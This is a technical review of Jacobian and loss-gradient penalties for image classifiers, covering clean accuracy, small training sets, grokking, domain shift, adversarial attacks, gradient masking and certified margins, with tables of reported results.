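A bound over a finite distance also requires a limit on how much the Jacobian changes. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) assumes that this change is at most γ in spectral norm along the perturbation, in which case the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest $\|J(x)\|_2$ over the examples plus γ. The Jacobian penalty reduces the first term but does not act on γ. The paper's training objective instead encourages a stable Jacobian along the attack.

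The earlier one-dimensional network is flat at the training example and steep just beyond it, so the first term is zero and γ is about 71 when τ = 0.01. FGSM has no gradient to follow from the training example. PGD can find the nearby boundary if a random start lands on the steep part. Adversarial training would then respond to a boundary that affects neither the loss-gradient penalty nor the Jacobian penalty.

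## Experiments on unattacked inputs: accuracy, noise and new data

A penalty on slopes limits the functions a network can learn, so it may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. It may also raise accuracy by making the network less likely to fit chance patterns in a small training set. Experiments show both effects, and which is stronger depends largely on the amount of training data.

### Norm and accuracy with a full training set

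Hoffman and colleagues trained a LeNet on all 60,000 MNIST training digits and a small convolutional network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They compared the Jacobian penalty, at λ = 0.01, with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on the test set, averaged over five runs.

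| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The Jacobian penalty reduces the norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. Accuracy does not visibly fall on MNIST, but it falls by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain that fall, since the 95 per cent intervals are ±0.4 and ±0.2 points. Weight decay alone reduces the MNIST norm sevenfold and slightly improves accuracy, so the further drop in the norm from 4.6 to 1.1 is a fair measure of what the Jacobian penalty adds.

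The norms depend on how the inputs are scaled. Hoffman and colleagues divide MNIST pixel values by about 0.31 and multiply CIFAR-10 values by 2 before training. If they differentiated with respect to these rescaled inputs, as is usual, a norm of 1.1 on MNIST corresponds to about 3.6 per unit of original pixel brightness, and a norm of 4.0 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 8.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the margins have grown because the norm is lower and accuracy is unchanged, but this does not follow without the score gaps, which they do not report. They also plot the regions of constant label on random two-dimensional planes through test images, and the regions are visibly larger with the penalty. These plots are better evidence about random perturbations than about the worst-case perturbation, because a random plane in 784 dimensions almost never contains the direction of the nearest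 boundary. If that boundary is flat, the distance to it within the plane is typically about 20 times the true margin.

### Small training sets

With few examples, the penalty tends to help. In the same CIFAR-10 set-up with 30 images per class, accuracy rose from 26.6 to 30.0 per cent, and with one image per class it rose from 12.9 to 14.9 per cent, where guessing gives 10. The gains on MNIST were smaller, at 1.2 points with ten images per class, 0.9 with thirty and nothing measurable with one. Combining the penalty with weight decay and dropout did better than the penalty alone, reaching 86.3 per cent with ten images per class, compared with 83.3 with no regularisation. No run used weight decay and dropout without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of that gain comes from the penalty.

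Varga and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 MNIST digits, with a new sample for each of ten runs. The random projection penalty raised accuracy from 96.99 to 97.59 per cent, more than dropout did (97.29). The best combination was dropout with the loss-gradient penalty, at 97.98. The gains are largely separate from those of weight decay, which added only 0.15 points on its own and 0.04 on top of the random projection penalty. With batch normalisation, neither gradient penalty made a noticeable difference on this task.

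Varga and colleagues trained on 2,000 labelled MNIST digits but chose the penalty weights using a separate set of 10,000. Someone with only 2,000 labelled images in total would have to tune on far fewer and might choose a worse weight. This matters most for the loss-gradient penalty, which they found sensitive to its weight, whereas the random projection penalty worked over a wide range of weights.

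Sokolić and colleagues compared their penalty on the softmax Jacobian with weight decay at several training-set sizes. A convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits reached 96.03 per cent accuracy with the Jacobian penalty and 94.00 with weight decay. With 50,000 digits, the figures were 99.35 and 99.10. The Jacobian penalty gave about a third fewer errors than weight decay with 1,000 digits and still more than a quarter fewer with 50,000, although the gap in accuracy was much smaller. A four-layer fully connected network trained on 20,000 digits with the Jacobian penalty was about as accurate as one trained on 50,000 with weight decay.

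The three papers disagree about whether the benefit survives on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows accuracy without and with each penalty.

| Study and network | Differentiated output | Small training set | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, small convolutional network | Logits | 26.6 → 30.0 (300 images) | 76.8 → 75.4 |
| Varga and colleagues, residual network | Logits, randomly projected | 55.63 → 59.24 (2,000 images) | 93.71 → 93.74, with augmentation |
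| Sokolić and colleagues, convolutional network with batch normalisation | Softmax probabilities | 60.86 → 66.15 (2,500 images) | 87.44 → 88.95 |
| Sokolić and colleagues, wide residual network | One random output, with respect to each layer's input | 55.69 → 62.79 (2,500 images) | 93.34 → 94.32, with augmentation |

"Augmentation" here means adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. The full-data figure in the second row is the best of seven penalty weights, each tried once, and the other six gave lower accuracy than no penalty. In the same experiment, the loss-gradient penalty reached 94.14 per cent and beat the baseline at six of its seven weights. Varga and colleagues' results therefore support their conclusion that gradient regularisation helps even with augmentation, but only for the loss-gradient penalty.

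One possible explanation is that the loss and softmax penalties, which shrink when predictions are confident, interfere less with fitting a large training set than the logit penalty does. But the comparison is confounded, because the networks differ and Hoffman and colleagues reused their MNIST value of λ on CIFAR-10 without tuning it. A smaller λ might have avoided their 1.4-point drop in accuracy.

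On ImageNet, Sokolić and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with their per-layer penalty. Without augmentation, the penalty reduced the difference between training and test accuracy from 61.5 to 23.8 points. Most of this reduction came from lower training accuracy, which fell from 89.8 to 59.5 per cent, while test accuracy rose from 28.3 to 35.7 per cent. With augmentation, test accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, from 46.75 to 47.51 per cent.

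### Flat only at the training points

Varga and colleagues had raised the objection that a network could learn a staircase, flat at every training example and steep in between. They tested this on a problem with one input dimension, where a grid of test points can cover the gaps between training points, something impossible for images. They drew 100 points from the curve sin(5x) between −1 and 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and trained a network with five hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They then measured its error against the true curve at 900 evenly spaced points.

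The learned function became smoother everywhere as the penalty grew, not only near the training points. At the best weight, λ = 0.03, the mean squared error was about a tenth of its value without the penalty. At λ = 10 it was about 120 times the unpenalised error, because the function had become too flat to follow the curve. (The printed errors, in units of 10⁻⁵, seem too small for data this noisy, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the values.)

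To check that the network could represent a staircase, they duplicated every training point 0.001 to the right with the same output value, which made the target flat beside each original point. The network fit this second dataset, so they conclude that the learning process, not a lack of capacity, keeps it from reaching such solutions.

Their stronger claim, that stochastic gradient descent is "unable to find" staircases, goes beyond their evidence, which covers one smooth curve and one architecture. For images, the best evidence is that the norm also falls on test images, where the penalty was never applied, as it did for Hoffman and colleagues. This rules out a network that is flat only at the exact training examples, but the network could still be steep away from typical images. Those steep regions matter for the margin, as the earlier example of a function that is flat at an example and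 steep just beside it shows.

Varga and colleagues cite the network's weights as further evidence that the loss-gradient penalty has a global effect. Without weight decay, a stronger penalty led to smaller weights overall. With weight decay, it led to larger weights until the penalty became so strong that accuracy collapsed. The penalty changes the whole network, but these results do not show that it makes the function smoother everywhere.

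### Correlation across networks

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) reported that trained networks with smaller input-output Jacobians tend to generalise better. Hoffman and colleagues cite this correlation as consistent with the idea that lowering the Jacobian norm reduces overfitting.

The networks compared in a correlation of this kind also differ in other ways. Those trained on more varied data, for example, would probably generalise better, and they might also have smaller Jacobian norms because they had to give the same answer over a wider range of inputs. The norm would then predict accuracy well even if reducing it directly had no effect on accuracy. The difficulty of the task can also affect both, since a network that has to memorise mislabelled images needs a large Jacobian norm near those images to separate them from their neighbours.

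Adding the penalty and changing nothing else is a better test than the correlation. The CIFAR-10 results in the first table do not follow the correlation: dropout gave the highest accuracy and the highest norm, 184.2, while the Jacobian penalty gave the lowest of both. A smaller norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy. The small-sample experiments show that adding the penalty can improve accuracy when data are scarce, but the improvement could come from some other effect of the penalty, such as slower fitting of the training set, rather than the smaller norm.

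Whether steeper networks are more or less accurate can also depend on which images are used to measure steepness. As the weight-normalised networks of Sokolić and colleagues got deeper, their accuracy rose, while the largest spectral norm of their Jacobians fell on the training images and rose on the test images.

### Faster delayed generalisation

In some tasks, a network fits its training set early but becomes accurate on test data only much later, a pattern called grokking. Walker and colleagues added the Jacobian penalty to fully connected networks in five such set-ups and counted the epochs until the network reached a set level of test performance. Their method, GrokAlign, also limits the offset in principle, but the derivation they use for training assumes models without biases, which leaves only the Jacobian penalty. The table gives means over ten random initialisations.

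| Task | Epochs without penalty | Epochs with penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |

In sparse parity, the label depends on whether a few of the input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. All 50 penalised runs reached the target, and paired tests showed a significant difference in every task. OrthoGrad, an alternative method that changes the gradients, was about eight times faster than the baseline on sparse parity but never reached the target on modular addition or on MNIST with squared error.

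This evidence comes from an intervention, so it supports a causal claim, which the correlation across networks cannot. But the claim is about speed, and training time was counted in epochs rather than hours. If the penalty makes each epoch take 1.3 times as long, as Hoffman and colleagues measured for LeNet, the speedup on XOR falls from 1.5-fold to about 1.2-fold. If it doubles the time per epoch, as it did for their ResNet-18, the penalised network finishes later on XOR than the unpenalised one. The larger speedups would shrink but not disappear with either overhead.

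The MNIST set-ups are also unusual. Hoffman and colleagues trained LeNet to about 99 per cent accuracy in 250 epochs without a regulariser, while Walker and colleagues' baseline needed more than 2,000 epochs to generalise. A sixfold speed-up over that baseline does not mean that ordinary training would become six times faster.

It is less certain why the penalty speeds up grokking. Walker and colleagues argue that it pushes the network out of an early phase, in which it behaves almost linearly in its weights, and into one in which it learns new features. Their theorem shows that, once the network has memorised the training data, a changing rate of alignment between the input and the sum of the Jacobian's rows implies that features are changing. It does not show that a penalty makes this change happen earlier. Cross-entropy poses a further difficulty, because the rows of their optimal Jacobian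 sum to zero, so the quantity in the theorem vanishes at the solution the penalty is supposed to encourage.

### New domains and shortcuts

To test accuracy on data from a different source, Hoffman and colleagues ran their MNIST-trained networks on 2,007 handwritten digits from USPS, enlarged from 16 by 16 to 28 by 28 pixels. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent without regularisation, 81.3 with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9 with dropout, 83.3 with weight decay and 85.7 with all three. The Jacobian penalty's gain is roughly 0.9 ± 1.1 points, so it may be zero. Weight decay alone helped about three times as much. As in the small-sample tests, they report no run with dropout and weight decay but without the Jacobian penalty, so the penalty's contribution to the 85.7 per cent is unknown.

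The evidence for the penalty is slightly better on the gesture dataset LaRED. Sokolić and colleagues trained on depth images of 81 hand gestures by six people, then tested on new images of those six and on images of four other people. With 50,000 training images, accuracy on the four new people was 46.8 per cent with the softmax Jacobian penalty and 45.1 per cent with weight decay. On new images of the original six, the difference was only 0.4 points. The penalty's advantage on new people did not shrink as the training set grew.

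A uniform penalty may not help much on new data, because it favours whichever feature differs most between the classes in training, whether or not that feature still predicts the label elsewhere. Suppose that a linear score has to differ by 2 between two classes. In the training set, a shortcut feature, such as the colour of the background, differs by 4 between them, while the shape of the object differs by 1. The smallest slopes that meet the requirement are 0.47 for the shortcut and 0.12 for the shape, so the shortcut supplies 94 per cent of the score difference.

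*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) addresses this problem by targeting its noise at suspected shortcut features. To first order, this penalises the Jacobian's columns for those features and constrains the others less. The Jacobian here is taken with respect to a learned latent code, whereas the standard penalty uses the Jacobian with respect to pixels. The method's success would depend on identifying the right features, which the standard penalty does not attempt.

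### A layer-wise penalty in 960 runs

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tests a penalty on each layer's own Jacobian. For a layer with weight rows $W_i$ and activation function φ, applied to the values $z_i$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \varphi'(z_i)^2\,\|W_i\|_2^2 ,$$

averaged over the layers. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to the layer's input. Like the layer-wise penalty of Gu and Rigazio, it is only loosely tied to the input-output norm.

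The study tests every combination of six regularisers, four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds, for 960 runs of small fully connected networks. The datasets cover images, text, tables and heart signals, a wider range than the image experiments above. Mean accuracy was 76.70 per cent with DREG, 76.55 with dropout, 76.43 with spectral normalisation (which limits each weight matrix's spectral norm), 76.36 with a loss-gradient penalty and 76.27 with no regulariser.

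A gain of 0.43 points is small, and the differences from dropout and spectral normalisation were not statistically significant. The significant differences rest on 32 pairs of activation and dataset, but four pairs share each dataset, so they are not really independent. Martnishn also claims that only the two layer-wise methods outperform the unregularised baseline on both clean and corrupted data, but by the paper's own averages, spectral normalisation did worse than the baseline on clean data, at 77.11 compared with 77.39 per cent.

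The largest advantage, 1.29 points over the average of the other methods, came on 3,500 MNIST digits with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted. Martnishn attributes the pattern to small training sets. This explanation fits most of the datasets, but on 5,600 Yelp reviews the method scored 0.02 points below the average of the others. Noisy labels may matter as much as the number of examples.

### Random noise and the choice of penalty weight

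The Frobenius norm is best suited to white noise, because small white noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts the logits by about σ‖J‖_F. With σ = 0.1 in the network's input units, the shift is about 3.3 for the unregularised MNIST network and 0.11 for the penalised one.

Hoffman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the test images and clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty kept accuracy higher than weight decay or dropout did. Clipping makes the test slightly different from the formula, because a black pixel can only get brighter. Each black pixel brightens by about 0.4σ on average, so the noisy digits are brighter overall.

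The value λ = 0.01 was chosen on MNIST by looking at clean accuracy and robustness to this same noise, while weight decay and dropout kept standard settings from earlier implementations, so the comparison favours the Jacobian penalty. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing because λ was carried over unchanged and the penalty still helped against noise in both the small network and ResNet-18.

The benefit was not visible on ImageNet, where Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 once at each of four penalty weights, from 0 to 0.001, and tested it under white noise. They suggest that the network may already have been robust to it, but did not test this. The penalty may also have been too weak, since the largest weight was a tenth of the one they used on the small datasets. With only one run at each weight, a small effect would be hard to see.

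Even where regularisation makes a classifier more resistant to noise, that resistance is weak evidence of how far away the nearest decision boundary is. If the boundary near an MNIST digit is flat and lies at distance m, Gaussian noise with standard deviation m/2 in each pixel crosses it only about 2 per cent of the time, although a typical noise vector is 14 times as long as m. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can reach it with a perturbation of length m.

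## Tests of the penalty alone under attack

An attack searches for the direction to the boundary that random noise almost always misses. If it finds a misclassified input at distance r, the margin is at most r. If it finds nothing, either no such input exists within the allowed distance or the search missed it. Robust accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that would survive every perturbation of that size, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

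### How much the choice of attack matters

Hoffman and colleagues compared four kinds of perturbation on the same networks. For each of 1,000 test images they recorded the fooling distance, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation at which the label changed. For white noise and FGSM, they fixed a direction and increased the size. For PGD, they repeated steps of 1/255 per pixel, with a limit of 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant times a term in the logits. That term stays positive until another class overtakes the correct one.

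The Carlini–Wagner attack found the shortest perturbations, followed by PGD, FGSM and noise. But for some images on the ResNet-18 networks, it found no perturbation of any size that changed the predicted class. The attack has no distance limit, and an image of another class always exists somewhere in input space, so these failures come from a poor search rather than a robust network. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the attack carefully.

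A network's measured accuracy can differ considerably from one attack to another. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same CIFAR-10 network at 51.31 per cent under 50-step PGD and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack, both with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In the same experiments, networks trained on plain FGSM examples with that limit kept a clean accuracy of 84.89 per cent but fell to zero under AutoAttack.

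### Gradient masking and the checks for it

Hoffman and colleagues found a clear case of gradient masking when they tested defensive distillation, a rival defence that divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax during training. Their network, trained at T = 100, seemed robust to FGSM and PGD at T = 1 but was fragile when attacked at T = 100. The temperature does not change which logit is largest, so the decision boundary was the same in both tests.

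The difference comes from numerical precision. Training at T = 100 tends to produce logits about a hundred times larger than usual. If two logits differ by 5 after division by 100, they differ by 500 without the division, and $e^{-500}$ rounds to zero in single precision. The loss gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM does not move the image.

The Jacobian penalty works against this kind of masking because it discourages large logits. But it still allows the function described earlier, which is flat at the example and steep just beside it. A fall in the Jacobian norm is therefore not enough to show robustness, and a tester needs attacks that would succeed even if the local gradient were misleading.

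*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends adapting attacks to the defence, using a variety of attacks, and showing that each attack has converged. Running an attack for more steps and from several random starts tests convergence. Accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation limit grows, since a large enough perturbation can replace the image.

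AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing poor ones:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy;
- the same search aimed at particular wrong classes, using a ratio of logit differences that does not change when all logits are multiplied by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

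AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) considers results under AutoAttack unlikely to owe much to gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to a series of defences that stronger attacks had broken. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) recount its first large test, on 49 published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight.

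The paper by Hoffman and colleagues appeared in 2019, a year before AutoAttack. Its best evidence is the Carlini–Wagner results, because that attack works on the logits and searches for a minimal perturbation, but all of the attacks in the paper use gradients.

### The sweep over λ

Hoffman and colleagues varied λ for LeNet on MNIST and for two networks on CIFAR-10, and plotted accuracy against perturbation size. Robustness to noise and to PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks generally rose with λ, while clean accuracy fell by varying amounts. They say that one can typically double the fooling distance without much loss of clean accuracy. The factor of two is approximate, because they read it from their curves and give no table.

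The margin only doubled, while the Jacobian norm on MNIST fell about thirtyfold, from 32.9 to 1.1. If the margin is roughly the score gap divided by the slope, the gap must have shrunk about fifteenfold. Most of the fall in the norm would then come from rescaling the scores, which does not move the decision boundary.

That calculation overstates the shrinkage because the two figures have different baselines. The norm of 32.9 is for a network with no regularisation, but every network in the λ sweep also had weight decay and, except for ResNet-18, dropout. Weight decay alone reduced the MNIST norm to 4.6, and all three regularisers together reduced it to 1.2. If the sweep's starting network had a norm near 4.6, the penalty reduced the slope about fourfold and the gap about twofold.

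Shrinking the gap between logits can lower the joint loss. Suppose an image has a Jacobian norm of 4.6 and its correct logit leads nine equal rivals by 10. Halving all the logits raises the cross-entropy from 0.0004 to 0.059, but with λ = 0.01 it lowers the penalty term from 0.106 to 0.026. The joint loss falls, although the margin in input space stays the same.

A smaller score gap is one possible explanation. Another is that the slopes between an image and the boundary fell less than the slope at the image, since the margin depends on the slopes along the whole path. The unreported score gaps would help to distinguish the two explanations.

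They also plotted MNIST decision regions on planes through adversarial examples. Examples made for a network without the penalty did not fool the network trained with it. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker with access to the penalised network would compute new examples for it.

On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-18 only once at each penalty weight. Accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks improved with the penalty, but accuracy under white noise did not. To make up for the single runs, they used 10,000 test images for Carlini–Wagner instead of 1,000. More test images reduce the sampling error for one trained network, but they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

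Distance may explain the difference. An ImageNet input has 150,528 components, so white noise with standard deviation σ typically has length 388σ. Noise strong enough to change labels may move the image far outside the region where its Jacobian is informative. Alternatively, the penalty may have made the untuned attacks less effective without moving the decision boundary much. A gradient-free attack on the same networks would help to decide between these explanations.

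### Four norms on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

Tsyganov and colleagues compared four Jacobian penalties, each the square of one norm, on WideResNet-16-10, a convolutional network, using CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes). They attacked the networks with FGSM and two-step PGD, both with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The table gives accuracy on TinyImageNet after the PGD attack, as the mean and spread over three runs. It also gives the number of products of J or its transpose with a vector that each estimate takes.

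| Penalty | What the norm measures | Products | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 20.2 ± 0.1 |
| Frobenius | Length of all entries together | 1 | 20.7 ± 0.5 |
| Spectral | Greatest stretch, with ℓ2 on both sides | 3 | 20.0 ± 0.5 |
| Infinity | Greatest stretch, with ℓ∞ on both sides | 3 | 19.7 ± 1.0 |
| Two-to-infinity | Length of the longest column of J | 5 | 23.4 ± 0.7 |

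The Frobenius penalty's gain on TinyImageNet is within the spread of the runs. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy under PGD from 11.7 to 13.3 per cent, while the two-to-infinity penalty reached 14.5, but it lowered accuracy under FGSM from 24.4 to 23.5 per cent. These effects are much smaller than the doubling of fooling distance in the λ sweep. The Frobenius penalty also left clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged (75.7 per cent, against 75.5 without it), so its weight may have been low.

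The attacks are too weak to show which norm is best. A second attack step cut the unregularised network's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 24.4 to 11.7 per cent, and there is no evidence that it found the worst perturbation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack on a range of image classifiers. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all those without adversarial training to below 10 per cent. Two design changes that seemed to help under the weaker attacks made no difference under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. A lead of about three points under two-step PGD could also disappear under AutoAttack.

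It is also doubtful that the winning method penalises the norm in its name. The estimator, TwINEst, first has to find the pixel value whose column in J is longest:

1. It draws a vector X of random signs, with one entry for each pixel value.
2. It computes JᵀJX and multiplies the result by X, entry by entry. Averaged over many draws, entry i is the squared length of column i.
3. It picks the largest entry and computes the exact length of that one column.

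TwINEst's estimate never exceeds the true norm, whichever column it picks, and is exact if it picks the longest, but the choice is noisy. On random 5,000-by-5,000 matrices whose largest squared row length exceeded the next by 0.1, TwINEst needed about 400 iterations to be consistently accurate. In training, it uses five products to choose among 3,072 columns for a CIFAR-100 image. The penalty therefore probably acts on a different column at each step, often not the longest, and this random variation could be part of why the penalty works.

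### A loss-gradient penalty on ImageNet

The strongest test of a gradient penalty without adversarial examples concerns the loss gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built on attention instead of convolution throughout, to minimise

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{4}{255},\quad \sigma = 0.225 .$$

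Dividing by σ converts the pixel limit into the units of the normalised input. Up to an overall factor of 0.8, this is the first-order worst-case loss for an ℓ∞ limit of 6/255, which is 1.5 times the limit used in testing. Training used only ordinary images, with the usual augmentation.

They compared it with adversarial training that runs three PGD steps per update. Both networks started from the same kind of pretrained model and trained for 100 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

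| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92 per cent of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, in 63 per cent of the time per batch. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the weight on the loss to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48 per cent but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the smaller differences at ε = 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarial training used 4/255 throughout. Under 100-step PGD, the penalised network fell further behind as ε grew but stayed within ten points, and both networks'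 accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

This evidence is much harder to explain by gradient masking than the earlier results, because the dataset is large, the attack includes a gradient-free search, and accuracy falls as expected when the perturbation limit grows. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial perturbations, so 51.58 per cent is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Why the activation function matters

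Earlier work had found gradient penalties far weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They made copies of a pretrained ResNet-50 that replaced ReLU with GELU or SiLU, which resemble ReLU but bend smoothly near zero. They fine-tuned all the versions, including the ReLU original, for three epochs, then trained each for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step PGD. The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 4/255.

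| Activation | Loss-gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 / 6.82 | 59.46 / 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 / 30.00 | 59.34 / 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 / 30.58 | 60.58 / 33.40 |

Smooth activations add about 23 points of robust accuracy when training uses the penalty, and one or two points when it uses adversarial examples. The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 17 per cent indicates that training failed. If the penalty had flattened the function at the training images but left it steep nearby, clean accuracy would probably be high and robust accuracy low.

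The failure fits two properties of ReLU networks described earlier. The Jacobian penalty gives the biases no gradient, and it jumps when a unit switches on or off. For example, a unit that adds a·max(0, wx + b) to a logit contributes either a²w² or zero to the penalty on a given image. Lowering b far enough would remove the contribution, but gradient descent on the penalty can only shrink a or w, which also weakens the unit for other images.

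SiLU computes t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for an input t. With a = w = 1 and wx + b = 0, the slope is 0.5, the squared slope is 0.25, and the derivative of the squared slope with respect to the bias b is 0.5. Because this derivative is positive, gradient descent on the squared slope lowers b, and the slope changes gradually as b falls.

The jumps cause a separate difficulty, because a weight update may reduce the penalty according to its gradient but switch on units that increase it by more. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue more generally that the first-order argument for gradient descent need not hold when the gradient penalty is not differentiable. Varga and colleagues, who saw no such trouble, speculated that a single update switches few units for any one input, so the penalty is nearly continuous in practice. However, they used penalties to improve clean accuracy on small images, while the ResNet-50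 experiment used a weight strong enough to compete with adversarial training. At that strength, even smooth networks failed with a high initial learning rate or without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

### How far the result carries over to the Jacobian penalty

The argument about biases applies more strictly to the Jacobian penalty than to the loss-gradient penalty. In a ReLU network, even where the logit Jacobian J stays constant as the biases change, the loss gradient Jᵀ(p − y) still depends on them through the probabilities p. Smooth activations should therefore help the Jacobian penalty too, at least at high penalty weights.

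However, ReLU does not always prevent the penalty from working. The small CIFAR-10 network of Hoffman and colleagues uses ReLU, and the penalty greatly reduced its Jacobian norm with only a small loss of clean accuracy. Their MNIST network uses the smooth tanh function, so the λ sweep on MNIST avoids the problem. Their ImageNet network uses ReLU, and they did not try penalty weights above 0.001. It is unknown whether a smooth version of that network would have tolerated a higher weight and gained more robustness.

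The 52 per cent figure does not apply to the Frobenius penalty. It comes from a penalty that uses the ℓ1 norm, which suits the ℓ∞ attack, and largely ignores implausible classes, whereas the Frobenius penalty does neither. With random projections the two penalties take similar amounts of computation, but that does not imply similar robustness. Hoffman and colleagues and Tsyganov and colleagues tested the Frobenius penalty, but neither group used AutoAttack.

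Another result from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggests that the norm is not the only property of the Jacobian worth training. For each image, they picked one class, favouring more likely classes, and trained the gradient of its logit to point in the same direction as a map of the image's edges. The added term depends only on the gradient's direction, so it does not directly penalise large gradients. The network's accuracy was 76.80 per cent on clean images and 35.02 per cent under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The Frobenius penalty, by contrast, depends on the size of the Jacobian's entries but not on where in the image they fall.

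### Classifiers that certify a margin

Khan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the margin from a theorem. Suppose that a network maps images to an embedding, a shorter vector of features, and never stretches distances around x by more than a factor L. If the classifier on top assigns the same label to every point within a distance r of the embedding of x, the whole system assigns the same label to every image within r/L of x.

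One of their classifiers compares the embedding with a learned prototype for each class and picks the class with the nearest prototype. r is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and to the correct one. If these distances are 5 and 1, r is 2, and with L = 4 the guaranteed radius in input space is 0.5. Lowering L may not enlarge the radius, because it also pulls the embeddings together and reduces r, much as rescaling the logits does.

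Their training method adds Gaussian noise to each image and penalises the network only when the embedding moves more than L times as far as the image. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, it does not push slopes lower once they are below L. On MNIST, the prototype classifier trained this way kept 52.9 per cent accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while the accuracy of the versions without the constraint essentially collapsed.

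Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical because sampled noise cannot verify L. The error can be large because noise in a random direction seldom lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. For small noise on a 784-pixel image, a rank-one Jacobian with a spectral norm of 10L violates the sampled constraint in only about one draw in 200. The radius given by the theorem would then be one-tenth of the radius calculated from L.

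*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two families of methods as the current leaders in certified ℓ2 robustness. One is randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's answer with its most common answer under Gaussian noise. If that answer has probability q under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(q) can change the smoothed classifier's label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For q = 0.977, this radius is about 2σ. Resistance to noise is weak evidence about an ordinary classifier's margin, but it guarantees a radius for the smoothed classifier. In practice, the program must estimate q from many noisy copies of each image.

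The other family builds the limit into the layers. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the product of the layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is also at most 1, and the margin is at least the score gap divided by √2. The Jacobian penalty does not provide such a certificate, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lipschitz Thinking* as requiring a single forward pass.

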